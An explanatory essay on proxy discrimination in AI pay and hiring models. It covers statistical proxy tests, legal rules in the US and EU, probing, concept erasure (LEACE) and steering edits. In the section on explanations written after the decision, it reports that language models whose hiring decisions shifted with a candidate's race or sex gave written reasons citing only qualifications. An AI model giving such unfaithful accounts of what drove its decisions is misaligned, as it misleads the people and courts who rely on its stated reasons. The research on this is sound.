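Sharma proposes a test that ignores the outcome and looks for any part of an input's range where one group is concentrated. The company divides the input's values into bands, such as tenths of the workforce ordered by prior pay, and calculates the group's share of each band. The test flags the input if the highest share reaches a threshold T:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

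Here π is the group's share of everyone in the data, and B is the strength of evidence the company requires, measured as a Bayes factor. The Bayes factor is how many times more likely members of the group are than others to fall in the band.

Suppose half of a company's workforce are women, and women make up 80% of the people in one band of prior pay. The odds of being a woman are 1 to 1 in the whole workforce and 4 to 1 in the band, so the band multiplies the odds by 4, which is its implied B. If the company has set B at 3, the threshold is 3 × 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.75, and the test flags prior pay because 80% is above it. If the company has set B at 10, the threshold is 0.91 and prior pay passes.

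Sharma fixes B instead of the share because a fixed share treats small groups unequally. A rule that flagged any band with a 95% share would require a B of 19 for a group that makes up half the data, about 614 for one that makes up 3%, and 4.75 for one that makes up 80%.

In the toy pay model, about 13% of the workforce earned less than $45,000 in their last job, and 96% of that group are women. The implied B is about 22, so the test would flag prior pay at almost any setting a company might choose, although the overall correlation with sex is only moderate. The test would flag prior pay even if the company had always paid fairly and the model ignored prior pay, because it measures whether an input could serve as a proxy, not whether the model uses it as one. Each of the 25 facts has an implied B of 1.5 and would pass. Sharma acknowledges that the test covers only simple proxies.

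The company also has to choose the size of the bands. Suppose sex and prior pay are unrelated, and 100 employees fall into ten bands of ten. Any given band has about a 5% chance of containing eight or more women, but the chance that at least one of the ten bands does is about 43%. Sharma therefore recommends flagging an input only if the lower end of a confidence interval reaches the threshold. A vendor that has to guess sex from first names needs the opposite correction, because wrong guesses make the bands look more mixed than they are. If the guesses average 0.9 for members of a group and 0.1 for everyone else, a band that is really 95% members will appear to be 86%.

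In one experiment, Sharma generated 10,000 records in which 20% of people belonged to the protected group, and set B at 19, which gives a threshold of 0.826. The group was concentrated in a different way in each of three inputs:

| Pattern | Group's share of the most revealing band | Mutual information | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share rises steadily with the input | 0.89 | 0.263 | 0.62 |
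| Share jumps in one pocket of values | 0.86 | 0.126 | 0.02 |
| Share is high for a value that 1% of people have | 0.85 | 0.012 | 0.18 |

All three inputs exceed the threshold, but a company that relied on correlation would have noticed only the first. With a weaker link, the shares were between 0.74 and 0.81, so the test would have flagged none of them. On the 1994 census data, the test flagged "husband" and "wife" separately. It also flagged China, India and Vietnam as countries of birth that reveal race, although mutual information ranked the United States above them.

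### Adjusting an input instead of dropping it

Companies usually drop an input they consider a proxy and lose whatever else it measured. Sharma suggests altering it instead. Length of credit history, for example, can reveal that someone is old, but a lender could cap the figure at some number of years and keep part of the information.

The general method trains a second model, the adjuster, to add a correction to each person's value. Training rewards corrections that lower the group's share of the most revealing band and penalises large corrections. The training data include the protected trait, but the trained adjuster calculates each correction only from the person's other inputs.

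In Sharma's artificial data, the adjustment brought every flagged input below the threshold. A small neural network used as the adjuster kept 68% to 88% of the accuracy that a strongly predictive input had added, and an adjuster built from decision trees kept 79% to 90%. Sharma also used 2018 census data from California to predict who earned more than $50,000. The test flagged education as a proxy for people who gave their race as "some other race", because they made up 29% of people without a high school diploma and 12% of everyone. Removing education lowered the model's accuracy score from 0.896 to 0.887, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At a middle setting, the neural network cut the group's share of the most revealing band from 29% to 16% and kept 77% of what education had contributed. Adding random noise to education until the share fell to about 20% removed all of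 its contribution.

That example used a B of 3. With B at 19, as in the artificial experiments, the threshold would have been about 72% and the test would have found nothing to correct. Sharma works for Upstart, which runs an AI lending marketplace, funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods. Kumar and colleagues recount that several senators criticised Upstart's use of data on borrowers' education, the same kind of input that the adjustment lets the model keep here.

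The adjustment would be harder to defend for prior pay. It works only if the other inputs together reveal the trait, and Sharma's artificial data included two columns built to do so. In the basic toy model the only other input is skill, which carries no information about sex, so the adjustment would not work. With the 25 facts, the adjuster could guess each person's sex and raise the prior pay figures of those it guessed were women. A man who had worked part time might then get a higher salary than an otherwise identical man who had not. This is close to the correction that would probably fail under *Manhart*, except that the company would be using a guess about sex instead of a record of it. Sharma says that the law has not settled whether such methods are permissible.

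### Fagan's three rules

A measurement becomes a legal test only when someone sets a limit. Fagan considers three possible rules for what he calls proxy power, the amount of an outcome that a protected trait indirectly explains through a model's inputs.

He thinks an outright ban on proxies makes sense only for perfect or nearly perfect substitutes. He gives the example of a college that considers applicants' high schools, some of which have students almost all of one race. If the college knows this and could select just as well on grades and test scores, its continued use of the high school begins to look like intentional discrimination.

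Fagan's main proposal is that if two models achieve a lawful goal equally well, the law should require the one with less proxy power. He imagines an employer choosing 100 people with a model that predicts each candidate's contribution to profit. With undergraduate major among the inputs, the model picks 60 men and 40 women. Without it, the model picks 50 of each. Expected profit is $20 million either way, so under Fagan's proposal the employer would have to drop major from the model.

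For closer cases, Fagan suggests a cap. Analysts could add the protected trait to a model and measure how much more of the variation in the outcome it then explains. If the increase is no more than, say, 5 percentage points, the employer could stop looking for a better model. Fagan accepts that this would sometimes excuse a discriminatory model or condemn a harmless one, but courts would not need an expensive analysis in every case.

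The toy example shows that this way of measuring proxy power can rank models backwards. With prior pay, the model explains 93% of the variation in past salaries, and adding sex takes it to 100%, an increase of 7 points. Without prior pay, the model explains 86%, and adding sex contributes 14 points. The model without prior pay therefore appears to have twice the proxy power, even though it recommends the same pay for equally skilled men and women and the other model does not. If prior pay revealed sex almost perfectly, because its random part had a standard deviation of $1,000, adding sex would contribute only 2 points. The model would then fall under the cap while recommending about $3,450 less for women. This happens because the increase from adding sex measures how much information about sex the model has failed to capture. Fagan warns that the measure needs careful handling, and also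 describes a rougher one that multiplies each input's correlation with the trait by its importance to the prediction. The rougher measure would rank the two toy models correctly.

The comparative rule has another problem with pay, because it takes the employer's goal as given. Dropping prior pay from the toy model doubles the average squared error, so the company could argue that the model is less accurate without it. But the model loses accuracy only because it stops reproducing the company's own underpayment of women. A court would first have to decide whether matching past salaries is a lawful goal.

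### When a proxy amounts to direct discrimination in Europe

Calling an input a proxy can have greater consequences in European Union law. An employer may justify indirect discrimination, but there is generally no defence to direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favourably on grounds of a protected trait. The claimant also does not have to prove intent. Weerts and colleagues argue that a model's use of a proxy can amount to direct discrimination if the proxy has an "inextricable link" with the trait and had a significant influence on the unfavourable result.

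The EU's Court of Justice found such a link between pregnancy and sex in *Dekker* (1990). British judges have required an exact correspondence, meaning that everyone the criterion disadvantages has the trait. In *James v Eastleigh* (1990), a council let people swim for free once they reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. The policy was direct discrimination because only men lost out, even though most men were unaffected.

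The Court of Justice has been somewhat less strict. In *WABE* (2021) it held that a workplace ban on all visible signs of belief was not direct discrimination on grounds of religion, because anyone may hold a belief. A ban on only large, conspicuous signs could be direct discrimination, because some religions require a head covering, even though the ban would also apply to someone wearing a large political badge. Weerts and colleagues conclude that courts look for a deterministic link between the criterion and the trait, not just a statistical one. Judges often ask whether the person would have met the criterion but for the trait.

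"Husband" and "wife" pass the test easily. In the census data, all 23 people born in Laos were Asian or Pacific Islanders, but the sample is tiny, and the Court has refused to presume that a country's citizens share one ethnic origin. Prior pay probably fails the first condition too. Some men earned $45,000 in their last jobs, so a low salary does not correspond exactly to being a woman. A woman could argue that she would have earned $5,000 more but for her sex. That is true of every woman in the toy model, but a real claimant could seldom prove it about herself. Her better claim would be indirect discrimination, which the employer could try to justify.

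To test the second condition, an expert can change the input and see whether the output changes. This is simple for prior pay but much harder for a complex proxy, because the combination of values to change may be unknown. A claim fails if sex was only part of the background. For example, a British tribunal rejected a sex discrimination claim by a woman whose manager dismissed her after their relationship ended, because the reason was the break-up rather than her sex.

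Weerts and colleagues offer their framework to help claimants and developers spot warning signs. They caution against using it to certify that a model does not discriminate.

### What the tests cannot detect

None of these tests can show why an employer chose an input, so they cannot expose the deliberate masking that Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned about. Evidence of purpose has to come from emails, testimony and the alternatives that the employer rejected. A test result can still matter to that evidence, because an employer that has a report showing that an input reveals sex and adds nothing else cannot easily say that it did not know.

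The tests also cannot show whether discrimination produced an input's values. Suppose women in the toy example have more of some unrecorded skill than men, worth an extra $5,000 on average in their earlier jobs, but those employers paid them $5,000 less than equally skilled men. The two differences would cancel on average, and men's and women's prior pay could have the same distribution. Correlation and mutual information would then be zero, and every salary band would have the same share of women, even though each woman's earlier salary was $5,000 too low. The tests can also flag an input whose values don't come from discrimination, such as scores on a strength test for a lifting job.

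The judges in *Ottaviani* asked how the university awarded rank instead of how closely rank tracked sex. A company can use a statistical test to identify which inputs need that kind of inquiry, but the test cannot replace the inquiry.

### Who should choose the threshold

Sharma lets the company choose B to reflect its "position" and its knowledge of the field. One suggestion is to calculate the implied B of inputs that people already accept, such as credit scores, and use those as reference points. That risks making whatever people have tolerated in the past the standard. Suppose that at the company where women are 80% of one band of prior pay, they are also 90% of the nurses, so the job title "nurse" has an implied B of 9. A company that accepts job titles and sets its cutoff just above 9 will clear prior pay, whose implied B is 4, without examining it.

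Leaving companies to choose how they test has led to uneven practice in lending, even though regulators can inspect lenders without waiting for a complaint. Black and colleagues found that every regulated lender they heard about tested its models, but that methods varied widely. They credit inspections as the main reason lenders test. The EEOC, by contrast, acts almost entirely on complaints. Since the study, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, one of the lending regulators, has removed disparate impact from its main fair lending regulation.

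Courts have been reluctant to fix a number themselves. In *Ottaviani*, the pay studies that the trial judge found most useful contained 33 measures of the gap between men and women, and 24 of them exceeded two standard deviations, a level that chance alone would reach only about one time in twenty. The women argued that this should establish a prima facie case. Citing the Supreme Court, the Second Circuit refused to adopt such a cutoff and left the judge to weigh the numbers with the rest of the evidence. Fagan expects lawmakers to settle on caps as they learn more about particular industries. The EU has already set a number for a related purpose, a 5% pay gap that can oblige an employer to review its pay.

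An employer should not choose the cutoff alone, because it could calculate the implied B of every input and then choose a cutoff that they all pass. A court can avoid part of this problem by asking for the implied B itself. Experts for both sides can calculate it from the same records, though they may disagree about the size of the bands.

The right cutoff also depends on what happens to an input that exceeds it. If the employer only has to explain the input, a low B does little harm, and it suits the Equal Pay Act, which already requires employers to justify their factors. If the input is banned, a low B would rule out the strength test along with prior pay.

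## Can a neutrality test be applied to what a model represents internally?

An employer that pays a woman less than a man for equal work must name the factor behind the difference and prove both that it explains the difference and that it is something other than sex. In *Lane* the Seventh Circuit required the factor to explain the whole difference, and in *Boyer* the Federal Circuit treated proving that the factor is something other than sex as a separate burden. Testing inputs helps when the factor is in the personnel file. But a model combines its inputs into internal representations, and one of these can track sex more closely than any single input does. Nobody chose or labelled that representation, so the employer has to find it before it can argue that the factor is something other than sex.

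### Naming the factor

The toy pay model recommends 39 + 6S + 0.4P, in thousands of dollars, where S is skill and P is prior pay. Earlier employers paid $10,000 more for the higher skill. Subtracting that amount from the prior pay of everyone who has the skill gives a new quantity:

h = P − 10S

It carries no information about skill. It averages 50 for men and 45 for women, and the rest is the random amount. Since P = h + 10S, the company could also write its model this way:

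Recommended pay = 39 + 10S + 0.4h

The two formulas recommend the same salary for every employee.

| | Prior pay | h |
|---|---|---|
| Carries information about skill | Yes | No |
| Share of employees whose sex the best single cutoff identifies | 67% | 84% |
| Part of the $2,000 gap between equally skilled men and women that it accounts for | All | All |

The percentages assume that the random amounts follow a bell curve. The company could say that it pays for skill and prior pay. A woman suing it could say that it pays for skill and h, which is a noisy measure of sex. Both descriptions are accurate, and we can't tell from the salaries which one to use.

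In the Ninth Circuit the choice would not matter, because prior pay is no defence there. It matters more when every input looks harmless. A company whose model uses the 25 yes-or-no facts would name 25 factors, each weakly linked to sex. But the formula adds those facts into one total that identifies a person's sex 85% of the time.

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, defined what the woman would be alleging. They treat a model as a program that makes "proxy use" of a trait if some intermediate result is both closely associated with the trait and influential on the output. For a pay model, the same intermediate result must both track sex and affect pay. Their measure of association runs from 0 to 1, and it is high only if the result predicts the trait and the trait predicts the result. To measure influence, they replace one person's intermediate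 result with another's, chosen at random, and count how often the output changes.

They tried this on a decision tree, a model that reaches a prediction through a series of questions, trained on 1994 census data without the sex column. Their program flagged the first question, about relationship status, because the answers include "husband" and "wife". It then repaired the tree by replacing a later question with a constant, which kept the first question but greatly reduced its influence.

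The definition depends on how the program is written, and Datta and colleagues proved that this is hard to avoid, because no definition based only on the relation between inputs and outputs can meet four reasonable requirements at once. Suppose a formula adds $2,000 for men using the sex column and subtracts $2,000 for men using another column that matches sex perfectly. The formula uses sex, so if the developers replace the sex column with its perfect match, a sensible definition should still detect a proxy. But the two amounts now always cancel, so the formula is a constant and cannot be using anything.

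Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, adapted the definition to formulas like the toy one. An intermediate result may include any fraction of each term, from none to all. Association is its squared correlation with the trait, and influence is its variance divided by the variance of the output. For the toy model, this gives:

| Formula as written | Closest proxy for sex | Association | Influence |
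|---|---|---|---|
| 39 + 6S + 0.4P | The prior pay term | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 39 + 10S + 0.4h | The h term | 0.50 | 0.07 |

The first formula does not contain h, because forming h means subtracting skill and the formula only adds it. An auditor who looked for associations above 0.25 would find a proxy only in the second formula. Yeom and colleagues advise against thresholds much above 0.05, and both formulas fail at 0.05. In a model they trained on real data to predict violent crime in 1,994 US communities, the single input most closely tied to race had an association of 0.73, while a combination of 58 inputs reached 0.85.

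A neural network is harder to describe than a formula because its design fixes which numbers it computes, but not how to divide them into meaningful quantities. Researchers often divide them using sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's numbers as a longer list of features, only a few of them active at a time. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that the same numbers can be decomposed in other ways. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks on simple logical rules, such as "exactly one of these two inputs is true", and checked every candidate explanation. Several parts of the same network could each reproduce its behaviour perfectly, and two different algorithms both passed a strict causal test. If a network with two layers of three units allows this, experts on opposite sides of a pay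 case could name different factors, each with sound evidence.

A court could apply the Act without choosing one description. Because the employer has to justify the pay difference, the court could require it to justify any quantity that the worker shows is implicit in the model and accounts for the gap. The woman could then rely on h even though the company never wrote its formula using h.

### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

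To find out whether a layer of a network carries information about sex, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes only that layer's numbers as input. They run the model on several thousand résumés from people whose sex they know, record the layer's numbers for each résumé, train the probe on most of these records and test it on the rest.

A successful probe, like a test on inputs, shows that information could serve as a proxy, not that the model uses it as one. If the toy company had always paid fairly, its model would ignore prior pay, but a probe given skill and prior pay could still work out h and identify sex 84% of the time.

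*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) proposed removing information from a model's representations and seeing how its behavior changes. It found that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether a language model relies on the information the probe detects. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes the method. Researchers check that the information is present, remove it, and see whether the model does worse. They then compare the drop in performance with the drop from removing the same amount of random information, and check that putting the information back restores performance.

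For a pay model, the same method gives an answer in dollars. If the toy company sets h to the same value for everyone, the average gap between a higher-skilled man and a lower-skilled woman falls from $12,000 to $10,000. So h accounts for $2,000 of the gap and skill accounts for the rest, which is the kind of breakdown *Lane* requires.

In a large network, the measured effect of removing information can depend on how the researcher removes it. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, removed information about parts of speech, such as whether a word is a noun, from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B. The model's error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random information left it at 0.69. A cruder method raised the error to 3.24, because it also damaged other useful information. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the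 Inside* (2026), erasure can also leave some of the target information behind. In court, the worker's expert would have a reason to prefer a crude method that makes the effect of sex look large, and the employer's expert would have a reason to prefer one that removes too little.

Even removing a factor perfectly may not show how much of a pay gap to attribute to each factor. Suppose a model adds $6,000 only if an employee scores highly both on experience and on a quantity that tracks sex. Equalising either score removes the whole $6,000, so each factor appears to explain all of it. The toy model avoids this problem only because it adds its terms separately.

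### How concept erasure works

Concept erasure alters internal representations so that a trait can no longer be read from them. The method of Belrose and colleagues, called LEACE, is aimed at linear readers, classifiers that multiply each number by a weight and add up the results. They proved that no linear reader can do better than making the same guess for everyone exactly when the groups have the same average on every number. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the numbers as little as possible:

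1. Record the layer's numbers for many people whose sex is on file, and subtract the overall averages.
2. Rescale and recombine the numbers so that they all vary equally and none correlates with another, which statisticians call whitening.
3. Find the one weighted sum on which men and women still differ on average, and set it to zero for everyone.
4. Undo the whitening and add the averages back.

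Suppose a layer of the toy model holds just two numbers, skill and prior pay. Men and women differ on average only in prior pay, so a crude method would set everyone's prior pay to the overall average of $52,500. The model would then recommend 60 + 6S. This removes the sex gap, but it also cuts the reward for skill from $10,000 to $6,000, because part of that reward came through prior pay. LEACE avoids this by first whitening the two numbers, after which the only weighted sum that separates men from women is h. It then sets h to its average of 47.5, and the recommendation becomes 58 + 10S, the formula the company would have got by training without prior pay. LEACE finds h without being told about it, so it partly solves the problem of naming the factor.

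LEACE does not block readers that use combinations. In the firm where team and grade reveal sex only in combination, men and women have the same average on each, so LEACE would change nothing and a network could still identify everyone's sex. Belrose and colleagues suspect that blocking every possible reader also destroys other information, unless you know in detail how the data arose.

A model can also recover some of what erasure removed if its developers retrain it. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the representations that BERT, an older language model, produced from short biographies, then used a classifier to predict each person's profession. The difference in its success rate between men and women, averaged over the professions, fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they trained the classifier again on the erased representations, accuracy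 recovered to 78.1% and the gap rose to 0.158. A company that erased sex from one layer and then kept training its pay model on old salaries should expect some of the gap to return.

### An edit that reduced bias in hiring

The most relevant test on modern language models concerns hiring. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models 111 real résumés from information technology, varied the names to suggest race and sex, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias. The warnings worked in simple prompts, where four open models showed gaps in interview rates below 2%. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name, location and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared,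 always in favour of Black and female candidates. The effects of sex were generally smaller than those of race.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the four open models internally. Using a separate set of invented scenarios, they averaged the model's internal numbers at each layer over prompts about men and over prompts about women. They took the difference between the two averages and scaled it by how much each number usually varies, which gave a direction associated with sex. They found a direction for race in the same way. Whenever a model read a résumé, they shifted its internal numbers to the midpoint between the two groups along each direction, at every layer and every word.

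The edit reduced the gaps to under 1% in most cases and under 2.5% in all. It also worked when the only clue to race was a historically Black college on the résumé, although the researchers had derived the directions from explicit signals. On a broad multiple-choice exam, Mistral Small's score fell by 0.1 percentage points and the smaller Gemma 3 model's fell by 3.7.

These are good results for such a simple method, and they show that the directions affected decisions, which a probe alone could not show. But a small gap between names does not prove that the models had stopped using sex, because the edit acts on only one direction per trait and a model can spread information over many. The scaling also ignores correlations between the numbers. In the toy model's two-number layer, it would set everyone's prior pay to $52,500 and lose $4,000 of the reward for skill, as the crude method does.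 No one appears to have published a similar edit to a language model's salary recommendations.

### When job-related content predicts sex

Suppose 60% of men and 40% of women have a skill worth $10,000. A model that based pay only on this skill would recommend $2,000 more for men on average, and this would be lawful if the skill were a genuine factor. Erasing sex from the whole layer requires men and women to have the same average on everything the layer represents. The model could meet that requirement by ignoring the skill, or by keeping it and recommending more for women than for equally skilled men.

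*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves in general that when a trait and a job-related label are associated, erasing the trait across the whole population either destroys the linear signal about the label or leaves the trait readable among people who share the label. The researchers tested this on chest X-rays, where they wanted to keep signs of a collapsed lung but hide whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. After ordinary LEACE, they could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Their own version, which equalises the averages separately within each diagnosis, recovered most of the diagnostic performance lost with LEACE.

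Their approach fits the Equal Pay Act better because the Act compares men and women who do equal work and does not require equal averages across a workforce. But the method needs a reliable label for each person, and employers seldom have one for skill. If an employer used past salary as the label, the method would preserve any discrimination in those salaries. The toy company has no label for the unrecorded talent that prior pay can also reflect, so erasing sex from the layer would remove the reward for that talent along with the shortfall in women's pay.

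A probe, like the tests on inputs, cannot show where a difference came from. The employer would still need evidence about the earlier jobs to meet the burden in *Boyer*.

Under Title VII, a model's use of job-related proxies might be easier to defend. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) cites scholars who expect most such models to pass as a business necessity, because training selects whatever correlates with the job. Workers could respond by using erasure to produce a less discriminatory alternative, which the statute lets them propose and which Fagan would require whenever it works equally well. If the edited model did nearly as well as the original, the parties would then argue over how much lost performance an employer has to accept.

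### Explanations written after the decision

Courts reject reasons that an employer thought of only after it had set the pay. A language model can produce a reason with every recommendation, and a company might offer that text as a record made at the time.

A model's written reasoning is poor evidence of what influenced its decision. Karvonen and Marks used keywords and another model to search the written reasoning of models whose decisions showed significant bias, and found no mention of race or sex. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name or pronouns changed. Its explanations discussed qualifications and never mentioned the candidate's race or sex.

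An engineer's analysis of the model's internals also comes after the decision, but it can describe a mechanism that was operating when the model made its recommendation. The company must have kept the exact version of the model, the full prompt and the employee's data so that it can repeat the recommendation while altering one quantity at a time. A company that rents a model from a vendor may lose this evidence when the vendor replaces the model. The findings of Méloux and colleagues are another reason for caution, because an expert hired for a lawsuit could choose the most favourable of several explanations that fit equally well.

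### Whether the edit is itself disparate treatment

Developers need data on people's sex to find the direction they erase, but the edited model does not need a person's sex to recommend their pay. Erasure therefore differs from the correction that pays women $2,000 more than men with the same record, which would probably fail under *Manhart*. In the basic toy model, LEACE gives 58 + 10S, the same formula as leaving out prior pay. If the company may drop prior pay because it disadvantages women, it is hard to see why it could not use LEACE to reach the same formula.

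The argument against editing the model is that the company changes people's pay because of their sex, even if no record of sex remains in the formula. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), as Datta and colleagues recount, New Haven's fire department promoted nobody after an exam because too few minority candidates had qualified, and the Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters who sued. The Court said the city needed a strong basis in evidence that it would have been liable if it had kept the results. But it accepted that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to make it fair to every group. Editing a model before using it resembles designing a test, while editing it after seeing this year's recommendations is closer to what New Haven did.

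Another part of Title VII bars employers from adjusting employment test scores by sex when hiring or promoting. It could apply to an edited hiring model, but it does not mention pay. Yeom and colleagues warn that forcing equal outcomes without asking whether a difference is justified may itself count as intentional discrimination. Erasure across a whole workforce comes closer to forcing equal outcomes in this way than erasure among people with the same skill.

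The Equal Pay Act creates another problem when the formula is applied to current employees. Setting h to 47.5 raises the average woman's recommendation by $1,000 and lowers the average man's by $1,000, but an employer that has violated the Act may not comply by cutting anyone's wage. The company could use the men's average of 50 instead, which gives 59 + 10S, but about half the men would still get a lower recommendation than before. If the company let those men keep their old salaries while everyone else moved to the new formula, the result would resemble the "red circle" rates that Corning lost its case over.

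### The case for testing only outputs

Many of these difficulties disappear if auditors examine only what a model recommends. The worker's prima facie case is about pay and work, so she does not need to know how the model reached its figure. Auditors can also test a commercial model this way when they can reach it only over the internet, whereas probes and erasure require access to its internal numbers. Output tests can also separate some causes. Where Keita and colleagues could detect an effect of the name, title and pronouns on estimated salaries, it made up roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap between male and female versions of a résumé, and the wording made up the rest.

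An output test, however, covers only the situations someone thought to test. Karvonen and Marks found almost no bias until they added ordinary details about a company. Results on one task also may not carry over to another. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) detected no gender gap in résumé screening by GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Born and colleagues found that both models recommended higher salaries for men. A test that changes only the name on a résumé cannot detect h, because both versions contain the same prior pay.

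Averages can also hide a proxy. Datta and colleagues imagine a bank that uses postcodes to approve white applicants for loans, and also approves Black applicants who have shown little interest in borrowing. Approval rates look balanced, but the bank still uses race. An employer could similarly hide a pay gap by raising a few women's pay until the averages matched. An underpaid woman could still sue, because the Equal Pay Act lets her compare herself with a man doing the same work.

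Fuentes and Mueller (2026) argue in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* that output tests miss associations that could surface later. They compared a model's internal numbers for statements such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with those for statements by beginners, and used the difference as a direction for expertise. Shifting Gemma 2 2B's internal numbers in this direction raised the share of candidates it would hire from 49.6% to 74.6%, and shifting them the opposite way lowered it to 24.8%. Stating a person's background could also shift these numbers along the expertise direction, even when hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups.

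The evidence about sex is weaker than this summary suggests. The paper lists gender among the influences on the expertise score, but the caption to its main chart reports no significant differences by gender or race, and income had the clearest effect on the models' answers. In Llama 3 8B, rejected candidates often scored higher on "expertise" than accepted ones, so the label may not describe what the direction measures in that model. The steering results do show that a model can contain a quantity able to change its decisions even when an audit of those decisions finds nothing. The Act applies to wages that someone has received, so finding an association that the model does not use would be a reason to monitor the model but would not by itself prove a violation.

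An output test is enough to start an Equal Pay Act case, and often to win one, because the employer then has to explain the pay difference. The employer therefore needs evidence of what the model represents internally more than the worker does. It can usually do without that evidence if it sets pay with a short formula and can justify each term.

### What no court has decided

No court has decided whether a quantity that a model computes can be a "factor" under the Equal Pay Act, or whether only the inputs count. If only inputs count, a company could defend the 25 facts one by one and would not have to justify the total that identifies sex. If internal quantities count, courts would need a rule for choosing between descriptions such as 6S + 0.4P and 10S + 0.4h.

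No court has ruled on what a probe proves, either. A worker could offer one as evidence that the employer's factor is a proxy for sex, and the employer could answer that the model doesn't use the information the probe detects. In the Seventh Circuit, where a worker must produce evidence that discrimination shaped a man's prior pay, she might also need to show that the model uses the part of his pay that resulted from discrimination. She could seldom do this without access to the model, and courts have not settled how much access an employer or its vendor must give her.

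The legality of erasing sex from a pay model is also undecided. A man whose recommended pay fell might bring a claim against an employer that makes the edit, and a woman might bring one against an employer that doesn't, if she shows that the edit was available and cheap. Under *Ricci*, an employer that makes the edit has an argument if it has already measured the gap and has good evidence that the unedited model would make it liable. Collecting that evidence creates records of how the model affects women's pay, and those records would help the women if the employer then left the model unchanged.
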